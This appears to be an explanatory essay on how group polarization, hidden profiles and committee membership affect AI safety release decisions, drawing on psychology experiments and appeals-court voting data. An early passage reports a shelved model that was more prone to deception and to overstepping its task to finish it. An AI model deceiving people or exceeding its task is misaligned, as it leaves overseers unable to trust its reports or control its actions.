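# How group composition shapes safety decisions in AI companies and standards bodies

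## What safety committees decide and what group polarization means

Before an AI company releases a new model, a small group of people must judge whether the risk that remains after testing and safeguards is acceptable. Psychologists have studied how discussion changes opinions in small groups since the 1960s. Their best-known finding is group polarization, in which discussion moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. If safety committees behave like the groups in those experiments, a decision about a model depends on who the members are and how they run the meeting, as well as on the test results.

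### A release decision and the people who make it

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and was more likely to overstep its task to complete it (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

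Tests can measure how often a model deceives, but people have to decide how often is too often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires judgment, because it bars OpenAI from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and no score determines what is sufficient. Four weeks before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had faced a different judgment about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that this model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company chose to prepare a release with stronger safeguards.

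Several kinds of groups take part in decisions like these. In an internal advisory group, employees review the evidence and recommend what to do. On a board committee, directors oversee executives' decisions. Outside assessors work for other organizations and examine a model or its safeguards up close, as four research groups began to do at OpenAI in 2026. In a standards working group, experts from companies, governments and universities write general requirements rather than judge individual models.

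A "safety body" here means any group inside or attached to an AI company that assesses risk, or that advises or decides on training, internal use or release. A "release decision" is the decision to make a model available outside the company. A member's "prior view" is what they think before the meeting. A "decision rule" is how a group turns its members' views into a decision, for instance by majority vote, unanimity, or advice to one executive.

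### From the risky shift to group polarization

Research on group polarization began with a surprising finding about risk. Stoner (1961), *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at MIT, compared the choices that male graduate students of industrial management made alone with those they made in groups. According to the legal scholar Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, twelve of the thirteen groups shifted toward greater risk. For example, the students had to say how likely a company had to be to prove financially sound before the risk was worth taking. After discussion, the groups unanimously settled on a lower probability than their median member had named beforehand. The students' private opinions shifted the same way. Psychologists called this the "risky shift", and others soon reproduced it in groups of men and groups of women.

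Most of the early studies used the same questionnaire, which *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) describes. It presents 12 everyday situations in which a person must choose between two courses of action, one much riskier than the other but also much more rewarding if it succeeds. *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* reports a later experiment that tested whether discussion or the need to agree caused the shift toward risk. The experimenters put 360 undergraduates into groups of five. Some groups discussed and then had to agree, some discussed without having to agree, and some had to agree without discussion. Groups in both discussion conditions moved substantially toward risk, while those that had to agree without discussion averaged their members' views.

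Belovicz and Finch (1971), in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon*, pointed out that almost all the evidence came from one questionnaire and questioned how far the findings would apply to other decisions. The doubt was reasonable. Groups did not always turn bolder, and on some questions they reliably became more cautious. Sunstein's standard examples are whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie report in Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from their 2015 book *Wiser*, that groups in Taiwan became more cautious on many of the questions that made American groups more daring.

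They argue that the median view before discussion best predicts which way a group will shift. The Americans began on the risky side of those questions and the Taiwanese on the cautious side, and each group moved further in the direction it already leaned. Stoner's earlier data fits this explanation, since the largest shifts came on questions where the students had started out strongly in favor of risk, while their views barely moved on questions where they had started near the middle of the scale. Risky and cautious shifts are therefore the same process with different starting points, and "group polarization" covers both. The name is misleading because it suggests a group splitting into two hostile camps, whereas members in the experiments usually move closer together.

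The pattern also appeared beyond the original questionnaire. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, collected the early studies on attitudes and judgments. In one pair of experiments by Moscovici and Zavalloni, participants answered on a scale from −3 to +3. After discussion, their average view of Charles de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their average view of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Shifts this small are easy to miss in a real meeting. They are also not always symmetrical. Fraser, Gouge and Billig used a seven-point scale on which low numbers meant risk. Answers moved from 2.42 to 1.67 on questions with a risky lean, but only from 5.27 to 5.45 on questions with a cautious lean, and they reported polarization only for the risky questions.

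Safety committees estimate probabilities as well as choosing how much risk to accept, and discussion affects both. In one study that Lamm and colleagues reviewed, people estimated how likely various events were, from 0 to 100 percent, and their estimates showed the same movement toward the extremes. In the Chicago Booth excerpt, Sunstein and Hastie illustrate this with a sales forecast on a scale from zero (no chance) to eight (certainty). A group whose median starts at six will usually finish at seven, and one that starts at three will usually finish at two.

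If release committees behave like these groups, a committee that arrives thinking a model is probably safe will leave more certain that it is, and one that arrives worried will leave more worried, even with the same test results. Both predictions are inferences from experiments on other topics. As Sunstein notes, experimenters measure extremity only against the scale given to participants, so a committee that moves from "probably safe" to "safe" has polarized, though nobody on it holds an extreme opinion in the everyday sense.

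Sunstein also distinguishes a group's official decision from what its members say privately and anonymously afterwards, two measurements that researchers often merge. They usually shift together, but they can differ. Under a unanimity rule, the most stubborn members may pull the decision toward their own position while the others privately keep their original views. A safety body's published recommendation is therefore weak evidence of what its members think.

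### Enclaves and deliberative polls

How far a group moves depends on the setting, and two settings come up again and again in the argument over committees.

Enclave deliberation is discussion among people who already share a view. The Chicago Booth excerpt describes how Sunstein, Hastie and David Schkade staged it in two Colorado cities. They recruited residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, checked that the participants fitted their city's reputation, and formed groups, usually of six, within each city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and participants recorded their views anonymously before and after. After the discussions, the Boulder residents' anonymous answers were more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs residents' were more conservative. Views within the groups also became less varied, an effect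 called homogenization.

A deliberative poll works in almost the opposite way. Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how organizers poll a random, representative sample of the public and then send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend in small groups with trained moderators, and put the questions they develop there to competing experts and political leaders. They then answer the original questionnaire again. Because organizers assign people to the small groups at random, a group can be like-minded only by chance. Sunstein's essay is mostly a warning about discussion, but he concedes that groups in these polls do not polarize systematically. He credits the setting, particularly the materials that present claims on each issue.

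The two designs differ in both membership and procedure, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. Much of the later disagreement is about this question.

### A shift, a loss of spread and an error

A group that polarized did not necessarily get the answer wrong. There are three separate questions: whether the group's average position moved, whether its members became more alike, and whether the group ended up further from the right answer.

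An example from Lamm and colleagues helps distinguish them. Four people hold positions on a scale from −5 to +5. The original example has no particular subject, but here +5 means "certainly release" and −5 means "certainly withhold".

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | +5 |
| Member B | +2 | +2 |
| Member C | +1 | +1 |
| Member D | −2 | 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | +2.0 |
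| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Only D, the lone doubter, has moved, and only to neutral. The group's average is now more favorable to release, so the group has polarized, and its spread has fallen, so it has also homogenized. No member became more extreme, and the members' average distance from the midpoint fell from 2.5 to 2.0. In a real committee, this change would look like one reasonable colleague being persuaded.

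The two effects can occur separately. If four people at −3, −1, +1 and +3 all settle on 0, their spread disappears but their average stays the same. The undergraduates who had to agree in silence similarly ended up averaging their positions. If everyone in a group that already leans one way moves one point further in that direction, the average shifts but the spread stays the same.

The table doesn't give the position that the full evidence would support, so it can't show whether the group has made an error. Discussion has helped if |*m₁* − *t*| is smaller than |*m₀* − *t*|, where *m₀* is the group's average before discussion, *m₁* is its average afterward, and *t* is the position that the full evidence would support. The four members have moved toward the truth if the evidence supports +3, and away from it if the evidence supports 0. In the Chicago Booth excerpt, Sunstein and Hastie accept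 that a group that leans toward the right answer will polarize toward it. But discussion amplifies mistaken leanings just as readily. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a task will take, and groups are even more likely to do so.

*t*, the model's true level of danger, is the hardest quantity for a safety body to determine. Nobody at the meeting knows it, and a release that causes no visible harm does not prove that the estimate was right. A company that collected private ratings before and after its meetings could fairly easily see whether the ratings shifted and whether their spread narrowed, but it could seldom measure their error.

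"Drift" is narrower than any of these. It means a change in a group's average view caused by the discussion's social dynamics or one-sided arguments rather than by better evidence. The group has drifted if D moved because nobody else voiced a doubt, even if D's new position is correct, but not if D moved because a colleague presented a new test result. Drift toward complacency leads to lower risk estimates or weaker precautions than the evidence supports, while drift toward alarm leads to higher estimates or stronger precautions. Before-and-after ratings alone are not enough to distinguish drift from learning, because both move the average.

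Averages can also hide changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard polarization measures may miss complex rearrangements of opinion. For example, if two members swap sides, both the average and the spread stay the same.

### What "composition" can mean

People who call for a more diverse committee may want members with different prior views, that is, different opinions before the meeting of how risky the model was. They may instead want a mix of professions, such as a security engineer, a lawyer and a biologist. Or they may want members who differ in employer and financial interest, which covers who pays them and who gains from a release, or in demographic traits such as sex, age or nationality.

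Group polarization depends directly on members' prior views, because the group's starting median sets the direction of the shift. Other traits matter mainly when they come with different prior views or different arguments. There is a hint of this in the early experiments, where all-male and all-female groups both shifted toward risk. Adding women to an all-male group that already favored risk would therefore not obviously have stopped the shift. People may still want demographic variety for other reasons.

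A group can be varied in one respect and uniform in another because whoever picks the members usually selects for one trait and leaves the rest to chance or to an earlier filter such as hiring. American federal judges, for example, share a training and a duty of neutrality but can differ in their prior views. Sunstein and Hastie report in the Chicago Booth excerpt that judges vote far more ideologically when presidents of one party appointed all three members of a panel. In many areas of law, a judge's vote is easier to predict from the party of the presidents who appointed the other two judges than from the party of the president who appointed that judge.

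AI companies offer the opposite combination. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as an internal, "cross-functional" group of company leaders, so its members come from different parts of the business but all work for the company whose model they review. This does not show whether their prior views differ. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are not part of OpenAI, and the protocols for their work include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Those provisions address financial interest and the movement of staff, but they do not ensure that assessors and employees start from different views about AI risk. People who trained in the same small field may well have similar views.

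### Four views of what matters most

Some people think membership matters most, and that a committee should include people with opposed prior views so that arguments on both sides are heard. Others put procedure first, and expect balanced briefings, private ratings and good moderation to protect even a fairly uniform group. Defenders of like-minded expertise answer that some ideas need shelter from opposition to develop. Sunstein's *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) grants this point, noting that people of low status often stay quiet in mixed company. A fourth group thinks authority and incentives matter more than membership or procedure, because a well-composed committee changes little if executives can ignore it. In line with this view, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety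 Advisory Group.

Controlled experiments on AI safety committees are scarce, if they exist at all. The people in the studies described here were management students, undergraduates, judges and residents of two Colorado cities, and none of them were deciding whether to release an AI model.

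## Why discussion moves a group

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. In persuasive arguments theory, committee members change their minds because colleagues tell them something new, while in social comparison theory they do so because they learn what their colleagues think and want to keep up with them. A balanced briefing should limit the shift if new arguments cause it, but will help much less if social comparison does.

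### New arguments for the same side

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s. In their account, each person knows some of the arguments that bear on a question and forms a first opinion from them. In discussion, people mostly give arguments for the view they already hold, so a group that leans one way hears many arguments for its own side. Each member learns a few new ones and ends up with more reasons for the view they started with.

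*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reviews the early evidence. In several experiments, participants' views became more extreme after they received new arguments, even though they didn't learn what anyone else in the group thought. Other experimenters could predict the size of a group's shift well from the number of arguments and which side they favored.

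On this theory, the effect of discussion depends on what each member knows before the meeting. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, imagine three people choosing between two options, with seven equally convincing facts favoring one and four favoring the other. If all three know all eleven facts, discussion may make them more confident but gives them little reason to shift. If each knows a supporting fact that the others don't, discussion strengthens the preference they share. On this theory alone, a release committee whose members all knew everything in the same complete test report should hardly shift.

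A similar example shows how honest discussion can lead a committee away from the right answer. Suppose there are nine arguments about a release, all of equal weight, five for and four against. A member who knows *f* arguments for and *a* against takes the position (*f* − *a*)/(*f* + *a*), which runs from −1 to +1. Each of the five committee members knows two arguments for release, and all know the same one against. Together they know all five arguments for release.

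| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member before discussion | 2 | 1 | +0.33 |
| The committee after pooling | 5 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Someone who knows everything | 5 | 4 | +0.11 |

The members started 0.22 from the position that full information supports and finished 0.56 from it. This change counts as drift because one-sided arguments caused it, even though nobody lied, gave in to pressure or reasoned badly.

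If the committee replaces one member with someone who knows only the other three arguments against release, the newcomer starts at −1. Pooling then takes the committee to (5 − 4)/9, or +0.11, which is the right answer, provided the four remaining members still know all five arguments for release between them. A newcomer who knew only the argument against release that everyone already has would also start at −1, but the committee would still finish at +0.67. In this model, a dissenter corrects the group only by bringing arguments it lacks, no matter how strongly the dissenter disagrees.

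The example makes committees look better than they are by assuming that members mention everything they know. If the useful newcomer mentioned only one of the three missing arguments, the committee would finish at (5 − 2)/7, or +0.43.

### Learning where colleagues stand

Social comparison theory assumes that people want to look good to others and to themselves. On many questions they admire one side, such as boldness in business or prudence about health, and like to think they are further toward it than most people. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote that being virtuous means differing from the average "in the right direction and to the right degree". When people learn in discussion that others are just as bold or prudent, they move further to get ahead again, and if everyone in the group tries to do this, the average moves in that direction.

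The main evidence that people shift their positions to win approval comes from experiments without discussion. Sunstein reports that when people merely saw one another's positions, they shifted toward risk about half as much as they did after talking. But he also points out that a colleague's position is information. Someone who learns that four capable colleagues consider a model safe has some reason to think so too, even without caring about their approval.

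Admiration for extreme positions may itself depend on arguments. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments in which 122 female undergraduates answered items from the standard questionnaire on risky choices. The results suggested that the students admired extreme choices because they assumed that people who made them had good reasons.

Both theories predict the same shift in like-minded groups, such as those in the Colorado experiment, so those groups can't show which theory is right. The predictions differ for evenly divided groups. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports an experiment that placed 455 undergraduates in groups that each contained two opposed camps of similar size. Social comparison theory implied that the camps would move apart, while persuasive arguments theory implied that they would move together, because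 each camp could offer arguments that the other hadn't heard. The camps moved much closer together. The whole group's average also shifted in the usual way, but that shift was small by comparison.

The camps converged less on popular topics. Sunstein describes a similar study in which opposed groups converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom is, and least on public controversies such as capital punishment. People have usually heard the arguments on both sides of a familiar controversy, so a meeting adds little. Whether discussion brings a committee closer together on a release decision probably depends on how many of the arguments its members have already heard. Members who have argued about AI risk for years may have few new arguments left to hear, though new test results could still change their minds.

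Psychologists long disagreed about whether arguments were enough to explain polarization. Sanders and Baron proposed in 1977 that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Daniel Isenberg concluded from a 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical review of the experiments, that both processes contribute to polarization, usually in combination, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

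Not every later result fits that ranking. Sunstein cites an experiment on giving up money for fairness that supported social influence but not persuasive arguments. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested the proposed mechanisms in simulated groups of AI agents. Groups shifted 0.19 scale points more when some agents had a written rule that made unfamiliar arguments easier to accept, but this effect was not established. The only established effect came from a rule that created pressure to conform, which reduced the shift by 0.23 points. AI agents that follow written rules are weak evidence about people, but the reduction makes sense because people who conform to a group's average don't move that average toward an extreme.

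Brauer and colleagues suspected that people also become more extreme by repeating their own views. They formed 35 groups of four undergraduates who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students talked in pairs for one minute at a time, on a schedule that controlled how often each one spoke and listened to others about each issue. Those who stated their view on an issue more often ended up with a more extreme view, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. In a second study, the experimenters told some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid them. Repeating a view had more effect in the groups that reused arguments.

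Brauer and colleagues think that each time people restate a view, they focus more on the considerations that support it and less on the rest. If this holds in companies, an employee who presents the same recommendation to a team, then a safety body and then executives may become surer of it without any new evidence.

### Shared identity

People respond differently to colleagues they see as part of their own group. Sunstein reports that groups polarize more when members feel a shared identity, and less, or not at all, when they don't. Friendly relations and the presence of a rival group also increase polarization, while physical distance between members reduces it.

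A variant of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments shows how identity affects what people are willing to say. Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several actors had confidently picked a wrong one. People ordinarily erred less than 1 percent of the time, but under group pressure they erred 36.8 percent of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three-quarters. Abrams and colleagues later varied whether participants saw the actors as members of their own group, for instance as fellow psychology students. Participants who did conformed far more than the others when they answered in public, but about the same amount when they answered in private.

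A show of hands among close colleagues may make their agreement look stronger than it is. This inference comes from experiments in which people judged lines on cards, a task with an obvious right answer. It may not hold for risk estimates, which have no such answer.

Self-categorization theory treats polarization as conformity to the group's most typical member rather than to its average. The most typical member differs little from the rest of the group and a lot from outsiders. One way to score typicality is to divide a member's average distance from the outsiders by their average distance from the other members. Suppose that three committee members stand at +1, +2 and +3, and that outside critics stand at −3. The member at +2 scores 5/1 = 5 and the member at +3 scores 6/1.5 = 4, so the middle member is the most typical. If the relevant outsiders are instead a rival team at +1, these scores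 become 1 and 1.33, and the member at +3 becomes the model for the others even though no member's position has changed.

*Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) cites research in which social categories changed the direction of a group's shift. Sunstein thinks the theory leaves many questions open and fits best where people can easily tell insiders from outsiders.

### Groups that do not shift as predicted

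Both main theories predict polarization too often. According to *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020), they imply it whenever like-minded people discuss a matter of judgment, regardless of how their opinions are distributed. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) adds that neither theory explains how its mechanism interacts with pressure to agree or with majority influence, which may be stronger than the mechanism itself.

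A majority can move a group's decision without any new argument. Suppose three members are at +2 and two are at −1, for an average of +0.8. If the majority prevails, the group decides on +2. Some researchers have used simulations to argue that majority rule produces most polarization. Majority rule would explain a shift in a committee's official recommendation better than it would explain a change in its members' private views.

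Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, found no polarization. They gave each participant ten points, worth half a euro each, to keep or donate to a refugee organization. Participants decided alone, then discussed the choice by anonymous chat in groups of three and voted, then decided alone again. In groups of people who had kept a lot, the average amount kept fell from 9.04 points to 7.19 in the group vote, then rose to 8.58 when members were alone again. In groups of generous people, the amount kept barely changed.

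Participants in this experiment may have shared a norm of fairness that moved both kinds of group toward an even split. The selfish groups also had little room to become more selfish. Groups selected for extreme first answers often look more moderate when measured again, just by chance, but chance doesn't explain why these participants mostly went back to their earlier choices. The group vote had changed their joint decisions more than their individual preferences.

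This result is a reason to doubt that a safety committee's decision can be predicted from its members' private leanings alone. Members who share a strong norm of caution might restrain one another even if most privately lean toward release. That restraint might fade after the meeting, as it did in the experiment.

### Facts that only one member knows

The newcomer in the nine-argument example could correct the committee only by telling the others about the missing arguments. Stasser and Titus tested whether groups bring out facts that only some members know. They asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight qualities that students generally valued, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read about only two of A's good qualities but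 all four of A's bad ones, though the group as a whole still had every fact. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know.

Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion often made the problem worse. Where the experimenters had tilted the information toward B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent after it. Students who had started with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points after the meeting, even though most of them had already known those points.

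Stasser and Titus argue that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and that a fact many members know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

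This result limits persuasive arguments theory without refuting it. Burnstein and Vinokur expected arguments known to only one person to have the most influence, because they are new to everyone else. Stasser and Titus agree that this can happen when the new arguments support the popular side, as they usually did in polarization experiments. But members tend to leave new facts that oppose the popular side out of the discussion.

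Disagreement did not solve the problem. In some groups the experimenters divided the information so that two members would lean toward B and two toward C, hoping that the conflict would make them share information more thoroughly. Only 12 percent of those groups chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups tilted toward B, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven groups with divided information that chose A happened to include at least two members who already preferred it. When both sides of an argument are wrong, they may never discuss the facts that would correct them.

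Later studies found that groups tend to make better decisions when members mention facts that not everyone knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unique information groups pooled, but only 0.25 with how much of their discussion focused on it. Mentioning every important fact once may therefore help more than discussing a few at length.

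Paying people doesn't reliably make them share more information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants to find the best option and told them exactly how much each characteristic was worth. The groups still did worse than if they had guessed, and the analysis pointed to members' limited memory.

People may miss the best option even when all the information is shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had individuals read the record of a discussion in which all the information came out. They still hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new information by how well it fitted their first preference. People do even worse when they learn their colleagues' preferences. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61 percent of participants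 solved a hidden profile when they did not know their group's preferences, against 28 percent of those who did. In face-to-face groups, 40 percent succeeded when members exchanged information before preferences, and 7 percent when they exchanged preferences first.

Experimenters design hidden profiles to make the first impression wrong, so failure rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often real committees fail. But similar conditions can easily arise in an AI company. One engineer may know that a safeguard failed under unusual circumstances, and a biologist may know that a test left out an important step, while everyone on the committee has read the same reassuring summary.

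### Rational shifts and independent judgments

Sometimes a group should become more extreme, as *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Nicolas Roux and Joel Sobel, 2015) shows. Everyone in the model reasons correctly and wants the same outcome, but a group has more information than any of its members. Better evidence justifies a move further from the starting point, so under certain conditions the best decisions for groups are more spread out than the best decisions for individuals.

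Suppose five people start with even odds that a model is safe enough to release. Each runs a separate test, and each result multiplies the odds by 1.5, so each person privately puts the probability at 60 percent. If the tests are independent, the combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. A committee that moves from 60 to 88 percent after sharing these results has polarized, and it is right to do so. If all five people read the results of the same test, the probability should stay at 60 percent, because moving to 88 percent would count one piece of evidence five times.

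Real committees usually fall between these cases, because their members' errors are partly related. A standard statistical formula gives the number of fully independent judgments that would be as informative as *n* related ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two members' errors. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each judgment has variance σ², the average of *n* judgments has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and *n*ₑ is the number of independent judgments that would give the same variance. Seven members count as 1.75 independent judgments if *r* is 0.5, and as about 4.4 if *r* is 0.1. At *r* = 0.5, doubling the committee to fourteen raises the number only to about 1.9, and no committee of any size could exceed 2.

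The formula assumes that members are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the group takes a simple average. It also covers only errors that vary from case to case and average out to zero. If everyone always underestimates a danger by the same amount, more members won't help, even if *r* is zero. Discussion can raise *r*, so the formula is most useful for private judgments that members record before they talk.

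Members who read the same reports and rely on the same tests will probably make related errors, but a company can seldom measure those errors well enough to estimate *r*.

### Selective departure

People can also change a group's views by leaving it. Sunstein notes that members may leave because they reject the group's direction, and that when many do, the group's tendency toward extremes grows stronger.

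In the earlier example of four members at +5, +2, +1 and −2, discussion softened the doubter's view and raised the average from +1.5 to +2.0. If the doubter resigns instead, the average rises to +2.7 and the spread falls from 2.5 to 1.7, although nobody has changed their mind. The member at +1 is now the most skeptical. If that member leaves too, the average reaches +3.5.

Departures shift the average only when they are one-sided. If the members at +5 and −2 both left, the spread would fall to 0.5 but the average would stay at +1.5. One-sided departures are plausible because people who object to a group's direction have more reason to leave than people who are pleased with it. If a safety researcher resigned from an AI company in protest, the company would also lose the objections they might have raised about later models. The remaining members would start the next discussion with fewer arguments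 on that side, and might choose a replacement who thinks as they do.

Ratings from before and after each meeting would not show this change, because it happens between meetings. To detect it, a company would have to keep the ratings of people who left and compare them with those of their replacements and the people who stayed.

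## The view that membership should be mixed

If discussion amplifies what a group already thinks, the most direct remedy is to include people who disagree with one another. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie have argued for this in work on citizens, judges, juries and companies. They worry that when a like-minded group is wrong, no member is likely to point it out.

### Why a dissenter should help

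The case for mixed membership rests partly on the idea that one-sided arguments and the wish for approval can push a group toward extremes. In the Chicago Booth excerpt, Sunstein and Hastie add confidence as another cause. People who are unsure of a view tend to state it moderately because they know they may be wrong. When others agree with them, they become surer and their views become more extreme. Agreement can therefore make a group more extreme even if nobody offers a new argument.

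Someone with the opposite view interferes with all of this. They probably know arguments the others don't, they withhold the agreement that makes people confident, and their presence makes it harder for the rest to think of the group as a single team.

Sunstein and Hastie think companies need such people because shared identity is strong there. A leader who says "We all built this company together" should expect polarization. They point to investment clubs, where people pool their money and choose stocks together. Clubs of friends lose a lot of money, while clubs whose members treat each other as colleagues do much better. Because this comparison is about friendship rather than prior views, it supports the point about identity better than the point about disagreement.

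American law already requires some agencies to have mixed membership. No more than three of the five members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, may belong to the same political party. Sunstein assumes that Congress simply wanted to stop one party from dominating such agencies, but thinks group polarization gives the rule a better justification. A commission of five Democrats or five Republicans might take a more extreme position than its median member held, and possibly a more extreme one than any member would have taken alone.

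Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, ask only for "reasonable diversity", noting that people who believe the earth is flat add nothing to a scientific dispute. This limit would be hard to apply on a safety committee, because some people who work on AI consider catastrophe a serious possibility, others consider it a fantasy, and each side may regard the other's view as unreasonable.

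### The Colorado experiment

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes the three researchers' best-known experiment, in which 63 adults in Boulder and Colorado Springs met in ten like-minded groups in 2005. Each group had 15 minutes to discuss each of three political issues, with instructions to seek a consensus. Participants privately rated their views on a ten-point scale before and after the discussions.

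In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group's average moved further in the direction it already leaned. The median standard deviation within groups fell from 1.17 points to 0.69. After less than an hour of talk, the gap between the two cities had grown by more than a third, from 4.59 points to 6.24.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If each average had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of at least 26 of 30 moving in the predicted direction would be about three in 100,000. The evidence is weaker than that probability implies, because the same ten groups held all thirty discussions, but the pattern is still very lopsided.

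The experiment can't show that mixing would have helped, because no group combined residents of the two cities. Mixed groups might have moved toward the middle, split into camps, or hardly moved.

The instruction to seek consensus may account for some of the lost spread, but it explains the shift less well. In the earlier experiment with 360 undergraduates, groups that had to agree without discussion just averaged their members' views. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), the published version of the Colorado study, also stresses that even the anonymous answers shifted. People who had only gone along with a group verdict could have returned to their old views in private.

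The groups also had no moderator or briefing materials, which deliberative polls provide. Sunstein and Hastie reply that their experiment "accurately reflects much deliberation in the real world". That is fair for many meetings, but a release committee has test results to read, and its members can ask for more.

The choice of topics could have distorted the results in either direction. All three issues divide Americans by political identity, which tends to enlarge shifts but may matter less when a group judges whether a safeguard works. But the issues were also familiar, which tends to reduce shifts. In response to the concern about politics, Sunstein and Hastie argue that groups also polarize on matters of fact.

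### Judges on three-member panels

American appeals courts provide the comparison that the Colorado experiment lacked. The courts randomly assign three judges to each case, so the same judge sometimes sits with two colleagues from their own political side and sometimes with one or none. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, on subjects where they expected political views to matter. They classified each judge by the appointing president's party, and each vote by whether it favored the side that liberals usually support, such as the worker in a discrimination case.

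The table gives the percentage of liberal votes in the areas where the two parties' appointees voted differently.

| The judge's two colleagues | Votes by Democratic appointees | Votes by Republican appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democratic appointees | 63% | 44% |
| One from each party | 51% | 35% |
| Two Republican appointees | 45% | 30% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. The majority's votes also changed on mixed panels, which is even more relevant to committees. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 63 percent of the time when all three judges were Democratic appointees, but only 51 percent of the time when one was a Republican appointee, even though they could have outvoted that judge in every case. Republican appointees changed less, with one Democratic appointee on the panel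 raising their share of liberal votes from 30 to 35 percent.

These differences affected who won. Across all the subjects in the sample, panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34 percent of the time. The figure rose to 39 percent for panels with one Democratic appointee, 50 percent for those with two, and 61 percent for those with three.

Some of the gap is simple arithmetic, because majority voting exaggerates small differences between voters. If each of three judges independently votes liberal with probability *p*, the panel reaches a liberal result with probability

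3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

In the areas where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time on average, and Democratic appointees 50 percent. From these figures, the formula gives 27 percent for all-Republican panels and 50 percent for all-Democratic ones, a gap of 23 points. The actual results were 29 and 64 percent, a gap of 35 points. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that something besides vote counting must help explain the larger gap.

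However, almost all of the excess is on the Democratic side. All-Republican panels voted about as they would have if each judge had voted independently. The calculation can't show whether these panels amplified their members' views, because judges never vote alone and their averages already include their colleagues' influence. But the result is a reason not to assume that all like-minded groups amplify their leanings equally.

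The size of the effect also varied by subject. When companies challenged environmental regulations, Republican appointees voted against the company 27 percent of the time on all-Republican panels and 50 percent of the time when one Democratic appointee sat with them. Democratic appointees changed much less, from 63 percent when they sat with two Republican appointees to 72 percent on all-Democratic panels. The pattern was nearly reversed in sex discrimination cases, where Democratic appointees favored the plaintiff 75 percent of the time on all-Democratic panels and 50 percent or less when the panel included at least one Republican appointee.

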